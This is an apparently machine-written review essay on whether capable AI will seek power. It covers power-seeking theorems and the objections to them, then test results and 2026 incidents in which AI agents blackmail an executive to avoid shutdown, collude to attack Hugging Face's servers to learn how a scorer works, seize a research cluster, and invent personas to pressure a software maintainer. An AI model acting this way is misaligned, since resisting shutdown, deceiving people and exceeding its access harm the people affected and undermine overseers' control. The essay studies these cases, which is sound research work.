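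These results are not true by definition. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one action leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal for only a third of random reward functions. Power is an average, so a large benefit for a few goals can raise it even when the other action is better for most goals.

### Why the number of states matters

Suppose a robot is one step away from four permanent end states: shutdown and three rooms. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them. The robot therefore has reason to avoid shutdown in the other 18, or three cases in four.

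*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, proves the matching result for a toy environment with the same number of end states: avoiding shutdown is best for at least three-quarters of permutations. The fraction grows with the number of alternatives. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

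Suppose the designers replace shutdown with a sealed wing of nine rooms, and the robot can only sit harmlessly forever in whichever room it enters. There are now twelve end states, and the best one is in the sealed wing in nine cases out of twelve. The robot is no cleverer or kinder than before, but the same reasoning that predicted it would avoid the harmless option now predicts that it will choose it.

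Thorstad uses a larger version of this as an objection. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a big network of connected states that an agent can never leave and where it does nothing worse than count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Defenders could accept this, but then the danger they describe could easily be remedied by telling AI systems about Dreamland. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad is sympathetic to that reply. But if an agent can treat a thousand states as one, we can no longer infer much about whether it will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

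Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this difficulty. They acknowledge in a footnote that their "most" gives every permutation equal weight, although some may be more likely than others in practice. A defender could propose counting only states that the agent has reason to tell apart, much as a tourist doesn't treat nine identical rooms in one hotel as nine destinations. That seems sensible, but it requires some knowledge of what the agent cares about, and the theorems were appealing because they required none. The theorems still hold in the Dreamland example, but fractions such as three in four depend on how someone chose to divide the world into states, so they don't measure the chance that a real AI will resist shutdown.

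### From avoiding shutdown to taking power

Thorstad also objects that the theorems concern the wrong behaviour, resistance to shutdown. That would explain why people might fail to stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the AI would be trying. To connect the theorems to disempowerment, Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents which care enough about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They don't prove this, and they write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking disempowers other agents.

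Their definition of power widens the gap. They define power as being in a better position to pursue one's goal, so an AI devoted to saving whales would also benefit from more of it. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare this to nation-states, which seek power without necessarily destroying every competitor, since they may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

This objection is strong against the argument that AI will cause extinction, but weaker against the argument that AI will dominate people, because an AI that people can't switch off has already escaped one of the most important checks on its power, whatever it does next.

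Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, so shuffled versions of those values don't predict its behaviour. He imagines meeting an old lady who needs help to cross the street, and rates helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become a robber. If he could also blackmail or murder her, he would choose a crime under most permutations of his values, yet the extra options would hardly make him more likely to commit one. Similarly, an AI that learned its values in reasonably well-chosen conditions may have had little chance of ending up with a random permutation of them.

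Thorstad is right that the theorems alone give no probability for any trained system. Turner and colleagues concede the general point, noting that designers usually try to specify good rewards. They add that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. But Thorstad's comparison assumes an upbringing that worked. He expects a superintelligence with imperfect training to conclude reliably that it would be better to shut down than to disempower humanity. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is correct, a system could reach that conclusion and still not act on it.

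Turner has since distanced himself from some uses of the paper. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he drew on it to argue that maximising an objective is an "unnatural or improper frame" for producing the properties people want from advanced AI. On that reading, the theorems give a reason not to build maximisers but do not show whether future systems will be maximisers. In a later version of the paper, Turner and colleagues added a footnote saying they assume that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals, which they consider roughly true only in some cases, such as chess. A trained system may pursue something other than its reward, as the chest-opening agent did with its keys.

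The follow-up with Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drops the assumption that agents are optimal, so it applies to a much wider range of systems, including some that learn from experience. It covers decision-makers that are *retargetable*, meaning roughly that a change of setting, such as a different reward, can redirect them towards different outcomes. If most of the outcomes someone could direct an agent towards require it to stay switched on, then most settings will produce an agent that stays on. But the result is still about the share of settings that lead to power-seeking, and developers don't choose settings at random. Thorstad expects many of his criticisms to apply to later theorems of this kind.

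### Power as a wider choice of lotteries

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, takes a more general approach, partly in response to Thorstad's earlier paper *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney's agent moves through a decision tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes, and it need not collect rewards along the way. It assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and maximizes expected utility. Each strategy produces a *lottery*, a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

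Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals with a *random agent*, whose utilities come from an unknown probability distribution. He assumes that swapping utilities between outcomes makes an assignment no more or less likely, that no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He compares several meanings of "a wider range". In the table, the agent chooses between options A and B.

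| Type of power | When A gives more power than B | What a random agent will do |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | More likely to choose A |
| Interiority | B's lotteries all lie strictly inside A's range, so A extends it in every direction | Almost certain to choose A |
| Permuted inclusion | As for inclusion, but after relabelling outcomes | At least as likely to choose A, but not always more likely |
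| Permuted interiority | As for interiority, but after relabelling outcomes | More likely to choose A, but not certain to |

Survival roughly fits the first row. A destroyed agent faces a single lottery because it can no longer affect anything. A surviving agent could get much the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information also fits, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. All-purpose resources such as money or computing power come closer to the second row, if they do help with every goal. An agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get such resources.

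Tarsney admits that real choices rarely fit these two rows, since almost every action closes off something. Relabelling outcomes makes more options comparable but weakens the prediction. Suppose going left gives an agent a 1/2 chance of outcome X, a 1/3 chance of Y and a 1/6 chance of Z. Going right lets it choose between two lotteries, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 of X, Y and Z respectively, and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Going right gives more power by permuted inclusion, because swapping X and Y in the left-hand lottery produces the first lottery on the right. But an agent that prefers X to Y will go left, because both lotteries on the right give it a lower chance of X and a higher chance of Y. An agent that prefers Y to X will go right. The two preferences are equally likely, so the agent is as likely to go left as right.

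Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what random agents will choose. For example, an agent might have two options, each affecting the chances of four possible outcomes. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and gives the other three equal chances. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that likes all but one outcome will choose the first option, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome will choose the second, for an expected utility of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing how many of the outcomes the agent likes.

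This difficulty matters less when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because hardly any other position could be better for it, whatever it wants. Even then, it may not try to seize that power if it already expects to do well without it. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.4 if it leaves things alone, 1 if it seizes absolute power and 0 if it tries and fails. It will try if its chance of success is above 40%. If it expects 0.95 from leaving things alone, it will need a chance above 95%.

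Tarsney's results are therefore most useful for predicting the behavior of an AI so far ahead that it could plausibly take control, which is also where Bostrom thought the case for unlimited resource acquisition was strongest. They are much less useful for predicting the behavior of AI systems with many rivals of similar strength, for which seeking power would take a lot of resources and be risky. An agent can also gain power in Tarsney's sense without anyone else losing it. In his example, friends ordering a pizza each have absolute power over the order, because they are all so deferential that any of them could have whatever toppings they asked for. When agents want different things and won't give way, he expects one agent's gain to be at least partly another's loss, but he hasn't proved when that happens.

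### Random desires and Russian roulette

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Dmitri Gallow uses similar tools but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He imagines a superintelligence, Sia, who has a random strength of desire for each way the world might turn out. He assumes that these strengths are independent, have the same average, and are equally likely to fall above or below it. In a one-off choice between two actions, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one would bring her power or resources.

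Biases appear when there are more actions or later choices. If her desires follow a normal distribution, Sia is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. An action with many possible results has an expected value that averages many desires, which pulls it towards the middle. An action with one certain result keeps its full value, so it is more often the best available (and more often the worst). Gallow measures this with

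$$\lVert P_A \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2},$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of world $W$ if Sia takes action $A$. It equals 1 for a certain result, about 0.71 for a coin toss and 0.5 for four equally likely results. The effect can be modest. In an example with three actions, Gallow puts Sia's chances of choosing them at about 38%, 33% and 29%.

Sia is also biased towards actions that allow more choices later. Suppose someone offers her five different prizes, one a day, and lets her take only one. If her desire for each follows the same distribution, the first day's prize is the best of the five only one time in five, so she will usually wait. The same arithmetic applies to the robot and its end states.

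But a bias towards later choices isn't a bias towards staying alive. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death and face the same choice again if she survives. All else equal, she will probably play, because many possible plans begin with pulling the trigger and only one begins with the safe option. The two biases can also conflict, since plans with many later choices tend to leave more to chance. In an online discussion of a draft of the paper, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in one such case.

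Gallow does find some support for Bostrom's claim that agents will protect their goals. Sia can keep her desires and later choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make her choose the first. Keeping her desires lets her take whichever prize she prefers, so she is more likely to keep them. He claims this only for some decisions, though he expects the mechanism to be common. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues instead that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

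Much of the disagreement between Tarsney and Gallow is about what counts as an outcome. Tarsney lets an agent reach the same outcome by different routes, so a survivor who does nothing can match whatever would have happened after its death. Gallow thinks a realistic description should include the route, because Sia may care how she gets somewhere. For example, an AI that wants digits of pi may dislike taking time off from calculating them to overpower humanity. If outcomes include routes, no option can offer all of another's lotteries, so Tarsney's results on plain inclusion and interiority no longer apply, and only the versions that relabel outcomes can.

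Gallow also warns that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". People asked to pick a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either. Tarsney replies, in effect, that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be enough to worry about. That is true, but he hasn't derived that probability for any real system, and he doesn't claim that the goals of future AI will be close to random.

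### From random goals to trained systems

Gallow proves that if an outcome includes the steps taken to reach it, then for every available action, there are infinitely many possible desires that would make it the single most rational choice. One action available to an AI is letting people switch it off, so rationality alone can't require it to take power, which counts directly against the necessity claim.

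Tarsney offers some support for the default claim. If an agent had random goals, planned nearly perfectly and could gain near-absolute power while giving up little, it would probably take that power. But developers don't pick goals at random. Training might make an aversion to taking power far more common than it would be by chance, or it might make the aversion rarer by heavily rewarding persistence. Shuffling rewards can't settle which, because that depends on how training affects real systems. Gallow ends his paper by calling for empirical work on whether future AI systems will have desires and which ones they are likely to have.

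## Why might a very capable AI not try to dominate?

If rationality alone doesn't require an AI to take power, whether it tries depends on its goals, how people build it and what it could lose by trying. Sceptics see reasons for optimism in all three.

### Evolution and the wish to rule

In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that people fear an AI takeover because they generalise from their own species. They say that our ancestors were often violent primates whose intelligence helped them win rank and leave offspring, and that this history has led people to confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, intelligence is only the ability to acquire knowledge and use it to pursue a goal, and it "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do".

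Zador and LeCun draw their evidence from other clever animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Males of both species do fight over females, so Zador and LeCun suggest that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. LeCun later added that political leaders often employ staff who are cleverer than they are, and most of those staff don't want the leader's job. He expects people to design AI that is likewise cleverer than they are but doesn't want to take over.

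The animals show that a creature can be clever without wanting to rule. Bostrom would agree, since his orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals. But the male elephants fight because they gain something by winning. They evolved that response over many generations, whereas a machine that makes plans could arrive at the same behaviour by working out that it would be useful.

Stuart Russell pressed this point on LeCun in a 2019 online exchange, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a version of his coffee example in which the machine has a button that switches off the person who might switch it off. The best plan always includes pressing the button, even though nobody has given the machine hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

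Zador questioned whether attacking people would be a robot's best way to avoid being switched off. In a more realistic world, he argued, a robot that did so would risk retaliation, perhaps from other robots whose only job was to protect people. A robot too powerful to be harmed by retaliation could protect itself more gently, such as by putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

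Suppose the robot has a 10% chance of being switched off if it does nothing. If attacking the person removes that risk but brings a 30% chance that somebody else destroys the robot before it delivers the coffee, it is more likely to deliver the coffee if it leaves the person alone. If the chance of retaliation is only 5%, it does better to attack. So a machine without instincts can have a reason to overpower someone, as Russell said, and the reason can disappear when people are able to hit back, as Zador said. Zador's defence is therefore weakest against the most capable systems, because people are least able to retaliate against them. A robot behind a force field would dominate people even if it never hurt anyone, because they couldn't check its power.

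LeCun also argued that goals adopted as a means to an end are much weaker motives than built-in ones, since otherwise orangutans would seek to dominate too. But an animal that lives alone has little to gain from ruling others, so its lack of interest is what we would expect if Russell is right. The comparison with political staff is also weak, because an adviser who wanted the leader's job would usually have to win an election or break the law to get it, and the leader can dismiss her. Some trusted subordinates have still become dictators. LeCun's adviser is a good model for the AI people should want, but the comparison doesn't explain how to build one.

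### The price of power

Thorstad's bank-robbery example suggests that an AI could find power useful and still refuse to do what is needed to get it. Thorstad thinks the usual arguments from misalignment fail to show that AI systems would pursue power to the point of catastrophe.

He accepts that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but hardly dangerous. Catastrophe requires extreme misalignment, and he describes two forms it might take. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the system gives far too little weight to whether humanity loses power. In *rapid swamping*, the system may give weight to that loss, but it can gain so much on some other goal that the gain outweighs the harm.

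Let $G$ be what an agent would gain on its other goals by seizing power, and $H$ how bad it considers the disempowerment of humanity. If the agent is sure to succeed, it will seize power when $G > H$. Underweighting makes $H$ too small, and swamping makes $G$ too large. Suppose an agent scores human disempowerment at minus one billion points and gives itself one point for every paperclip, with no upper limit. A plan that produces two billion extra paperclips would then outweigh the harm. If the agent could earn at most a thousand points from paperclips, no number of them would outweigh it.

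Those who expect catastrophe usually say that training could produce either fault by accident. In one case Thorstad discusses, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent trained to harvest trees where they were plentiful learned to chop as fast as possible, and in new surroundings it cut down the forest. Thorstad replies that many such examples involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the misalignment a catastrophe would require. He thinks a language model is much less likely to settle on such a crude goal, because it has learned from text on nearly every area of human knowledge.

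These failures are far less serious than a coup, partly because the agents could do so little. An agent that cuts down every tree in a simulated world has done about as much damage as that world allows. Broader training should make such mistakes rarer, but it can't cover every situation. In particular, no developer can safely give a system a real opportunity to take over a civilisation to see what it does.

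Thorstad also relies on a language model's answers about its own behaviour. Besides asking GPT-4o about infecting people with tumours, which it refused to do, he asked whether it would collect keys and ignore the chests they open. It answered that this would be a poor strategy because the game gave points for opened chests and none for keys. This answer shows a good grasp of the rules, but the same reasoning would have supported hoarding keys if the game had given points for them.

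The refusal to infect anyone is better evidence, because the model gave moral reasons. Its strength as evidence about conduct depends on how likely a badly disposed model would be to give the same answer. Suppose 99% of models that would behave well give this answer, and so do 95% of those that would not. Someone who initially gave the model a 50% chance of being well disposed should then raise that to 51%. The two percentages are probably close, because developers train models to give decent answers in conversation. Thorstad himself remarks that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would gain nothing by announcing it. To learn whether a model acts on the morals it states, researchers have to give it tools and a reason to misbehave, then watch what it does.

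### Small tasks and plain instructions

Another way to keep an AI from seeking power is to give it only tasks that need little power. LeCun pointed out that once the robot has brought the coffee, it no longer has any reason to protect itself, and its owner can turn it off. A deadline would also stop Bostrom's paperclip counter, which keeps recounting its 32 paperclips only because its task never ends. But the robot still has a reason to protect itself before the coffee arrives, which is when Russell's machine presses its button. Short tasks are safer mainly because seizing power would take too long to help before the deadline.

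The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed building advanced AI as many services, each with a limited task such as translating a document, designing a part or checking a proof, rather than as one agent with lasting goals. People would choose the services and decide what to do with the results, so they would still make the long-term plans.

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that even agents with broader tasks can be fairly safe if they are *language agents*. In these agents, as Tarsney explains, a language model plans how to achieve an objective that a person has stated in ordinary language, and software carries out the plan and revises it as results come in. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think such agents are easier to align than those that learn only by reinforcement, in which a program tries things and receives a numerical reward. They reason that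 people can read the objective, and that the model already contains a great deal of information about what people mean by such sentences. Someone who asks for a quick cure for cancer, for example, wouldn't need to add a rule against infecting the patients.

This improves on the literal-minded machine in Russell's cancer story. But the two kinds of agent have become less distinct since 2023, because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement to teach language models to complete long tasks. The user states a goal in writing, while the model's habits also reflect whatever earned rewards in training. Tarsney mentions the argument for language agents and says it remains unclear how hard alignment will be.

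Limited services also have a commercial disadvantage. Tarsney expects people to choose to build increasingly independent agents, because a system that can carry out a complex plan alone can replace a worker. A system working alone would finish a job with forty one-minute steps in forty minutes. If it had to wait ten minutes for a person's approval after every step, the job would take more than seven hours, and the employer would still have to pay the person. A firm could sensibly accept that delay for a surgical plan but will be reluctant to accept it for ordinary office work. Several limited services also become close to an agent once a company has another program decide which to call next.

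In the 2019 debate, LeCun answered that independent systems would have safeguards. He said cars would be deadly without brakes, but nobody is stupid enough to leave them out. Another participant, Richard Mallah, replied that there are too many exceptions to write each one into a machine's objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

LeCun, who worked at Facebook, then said that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He took this as proof that people correct bad objectives when problems appear, while Russell took it as proof that clever people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions. Both descriptions are accurate. Facebook could correct its mistake because it still controlled the software, and LeCun eventually identified this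 control as the point of disagreement. He thought it very unlikely that anyone would accidentally build a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had an objective nobody could change.

His confidence rested partly on the state of AI in 2019, when he said that essentially no AI system was autonomous and that nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies for reaching an objective in the real world. That was reasonable then, but it is no longer reassuring after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

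Russell agrees that better designs are possible. He would build machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore avoid interfering with things whose value is unclear to them. Such a machine would have a reason to accept correction, since a person trying to switch it off may have information the machine lacks. If the design works in very capable systems, it would show that AI need not dominate or harm people, but it would protect them only if developers adopted it.

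### What people have to offer

Even an AI with goals that conflict with ours might prefer trade to war. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, treat the matter as a game between humanity and a capable, misaligned AI. Each player can attack the other or leave it alone. The payoffs are illustrative:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
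| **People leave AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, though they would have got 3,000 each by keeping the peace. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein think that present law puts people and AI in this position. An AI is its developer's property, and a developer who finds that the AI has the wrong goals will want to reprogram it or turn it off, which gives the AI a reason to attack first.

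A peace treaty wouldn't solve the problem, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein would instead allow AI systems to make contracts, own property and sue those who damage them, as corporations already can. An AI might then design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. In their model, each deal earns each side only 3 points, but the two sides can keep making deals, and after 1,667 of them each has earned more than the 5,000 points it could have won by attacking.

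This total counts a deal in the distant future as fully as one made today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later deals would, in general, just raise the number needed. That holds only for very patient players. If each deal counts for 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth

$$\frac{3}{1-0.999} = 3{,}000,$$

so the 5,000 points from an attack are worth more than trading forever. For trade to win, the discount has to be below 0.06% per deal. A small risk that the relationship will break down each time has the same effect as a discount.

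Peace also depends on trust. A player who expects to be attacked does better by attacking, because that earns 1,000 points and trading earns nothing. If a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000 points, each side should trade only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Legal rights would make peace possible where the original game ruled it out, but an AI would also have to believe that people would keep respecting those rights as it became more capable.

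Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade can reduce conflict between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Among studies of nations, about twice as many link trade with peace as find the opposite. This is decent evidence that trade restrains people who will keep needing one another, but weaker evidence about an AI that may stop needing people.

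They concede that their proposal fails if people have nothing left to offer, because the AI's best strategy would again be to seize what people own. They expect that point to come later than many assume because of *comparative advantage*. Suppose an AI can complete either 100 engineering designs or 10 cable repairs in an hour, and a person can complete only one of either. The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up ten designs for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only one. If the AI pays the person the equivalent of five designs per repair, both are better off.

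The example shows that some price would suit both sides, but that price might not buy the person enough to eat. The AI might also do better than by trading if it took the land and electricity that support the person and used them to run a repair robot.

For now, AI systems need people to keep their hardware running. *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About*, an opinion article from the Mercatus Center, argues that any AI clever enough to want to survive would realise that it would not outlast humanity. Nobody would pay the server bills, squirrels would chew through the fibre-optic cables, and the cooling fans would break. Any survivors would also fight back. This is a strong argument against an early attempt at extermination.

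An AI's need for people is a weak argument against domination. The same article expects such an AI to resist being shut down, and to keep people somewhat like domestic animals by rewarding those who serve it. Slaveholders needed the people they enslaved, and that didn't make anyone free. Salib and Goldstein note that AI systems can already plan and carry out physical tasks with robots. That is a long way from running power stations and chip factories without people, so the need for people could protect them for years, but this protection will weaken as robots take over more of the work.

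These arguments refute the necessity claim, because nothing in the replies rules out a very capable AI that cares about people, has only limited tasks or does better by trading. But they don't guarantee that AI will be safe. Yoshua Bengio suggested in 2019 that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of getting AI's values right, while Russell was not. If failure meant that everyone died, the remaining 0.1% would mean about eight million expected deaths.

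## What do today's AI systems do when tested or deployed?

An AI model that does something harmful in a test may have sought power, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. It may instead have kept pursuing a narrow task beyond the limits its operators intended. Or it may have made a mistake, such as believing that a real company was part of the exercise.

### Blackmail in a fictional office

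The best-known staged experiment is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, published by Anthropic. They made 16 models from several developers email assistants at a fictional company and let them send messages without approval. In the main scenario, the model's instructions gave it a goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The company's emails showed that its strategy had changed, that an executive was going to shut the model down that afternoon, and that he was having an affair.

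Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Lynch and colleagues then changed one element at a time, and the results were roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. The threat of replacement could lead models to blackmail even when they shared the company's goals, and a clash of goals could lead them to leak confidential documents even without that threat. With neither a threat nor a clash of goals, the models almost always behaved well.

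In one variation, Claude Opus 4 had to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was a test. This counts against the idea that the model was only playing along with an obvious fiction, but doesn't rule it out. The model reached its own conclusion in each run, and whatever led to that conclusion may also have affected what it did next.

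Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, criticised this line of research in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers reported striking conversations with chimpanzees, but a closer look at one, Nim Chimpsky, suggested he was mostly imitating his trainers. Summerfield and colleagues think studies of scheming AI make similar mistakes. Many rely on anecdotes, lack proper control conditions, and describe a model's output in words like "wants" and "pretends" without showing that those words fit. Some prompts push a model towards misconduct, for example by telling it to achieve its goal at all costs.

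*Agentic Misalignment* answers the first two complaints fairly well, because it repeated each scenario many times and compared it with versions without the pressure. It is more vulnerable to the complaint that its scenarios are contrived. The emails supplied a threat, a secret and a deadline, and left the model few other ways to save itself. A system trained on thousands of thrillers could recognise that plot and continue it. The 96% figure therefore shows that a model can choose blackmail under pressure, but does not indicate how often an office assistant would do so.

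Newer models do much better in these scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no misconduct in them, according to its system card (2025), Anthropic's published account of the model's safety tests. But the model's responses fairly often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test, and misconduct rose in some cases when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to recognising tests. A good score on a well-known test may reflect better values or recognition of the test.

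### The attack on Hugging Face

The incidents of 2026 are harder to dismiss as contrived, because nobody staged them. In early July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent received software with a known flaw and had to use it to retrieve a hidden code. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were unintentionally impossible.

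OpenAI let three outside investigators, two from the evaluation group METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, spend six days at its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained passwords and some private data. By 19 July, agents had also taken full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

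Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct code for any task. But they believed the program would also check whether they had found the code in the intended way, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

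The evidence on motive comes from the agents' written reasoning. The investigators had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in gaining passwords or shared computing resources more generally. Understanding or reaching the scorer was the main motive for about 60. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely, and written reasoning may leave out part of what drives a model.

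In the transcripts, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical. This contradicts a late July report in Fortune (2026) that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". Over 90% of the agents already active in the group still joined in. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and the group dropped a plan to email a dataset's owner after one agent objected that this would be manipulative. A search of all the transcripts found no agent that tried to alert a person.

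This is strong evidence that AI agents can do serious harm that nobody asked for, but not that they have a drive to dominate, because none of the reported aims was power over people. The agents were trying to get a passing mark and searched another company's computers for clues. But Russell's coffee robot also has a narrow aim, and it still disables its off switch. The 66 agents that sought passwords or computing resources in general were seeking things useful for almost any goal. OpenAI adds that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect whatever might be useful to the group. In Thorstad's terms, the incident supports the claim that some agents will pursue power when it is useful, but leaves open whether they would pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity.

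The conditions were unusual because OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses in its public products. In a later test with the public ChatGPT set-up, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training had rewarded it. This suggests that the cheating was a learned habit, which developers can train away if they notice it in time. OpenAI did not catch it in time. One of its teams saw early signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know what those signs meant.

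Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She expects agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within six months. That operation could recruit newer models and gradually gain control of the company. A reader replied that the explanation may be simpler, because communicating, hiding information or influencing whoever is grading it may help a system that is trying very hard to finish a task.

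The reader's explanation fits the transcripts better, but it is only partly reassuring, since a system could still take over a company to complete a task. Cotra's forecast has a different weakness, because it depends on agents becoming more capable, pursuing goals that outlast a single test, and concentrating on deceiving people, and nobody has yet observed the last two on this scale. She concedes that these agents were not trying very hard to be stealthy.

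### The British test runs

On 28 July 2026 the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* traces it to a hacking exercise that the institute had run 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. That is

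$$\frac{10}{122} \approx 8.2\%$$

of runs. All but two of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates for individual models therefore vary widely:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

In the worst case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. Scientific American reports that AISI called this the clearest case it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without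 specific instructions to do so.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the agents didn't have to break out of anything. The runs were also not independent. Most of the actions came from one long effort by one agent, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The 8.2% figure is therefore not an estimate of how likely a model is to misbehave in ordinary use. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

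AISI attributes the agents' misbehavior to persistence in trying to complete a difficult exercise. In some runs, faulty instructions had also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But this can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI is also unsure when, or whether, the agent understood that the people it was deceiving were real.

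Part of Summerfield's criticism doesn't apply to these runs, which come from the institute where most of his co-authors worked, because nobody had written a plot around the agent or told it to deceive anyone. The task did involve hacking, though, and a model may treat deception as part of a hacking exercise.

### Intrusions by mistake

The Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, a model broke into the real systems of an outside organisation. Three organisations were affected, one of them in four of the six runs. This rate can't fairly be compared with AISI's, because AISI counted failed attempts too and had given every agent internet access.

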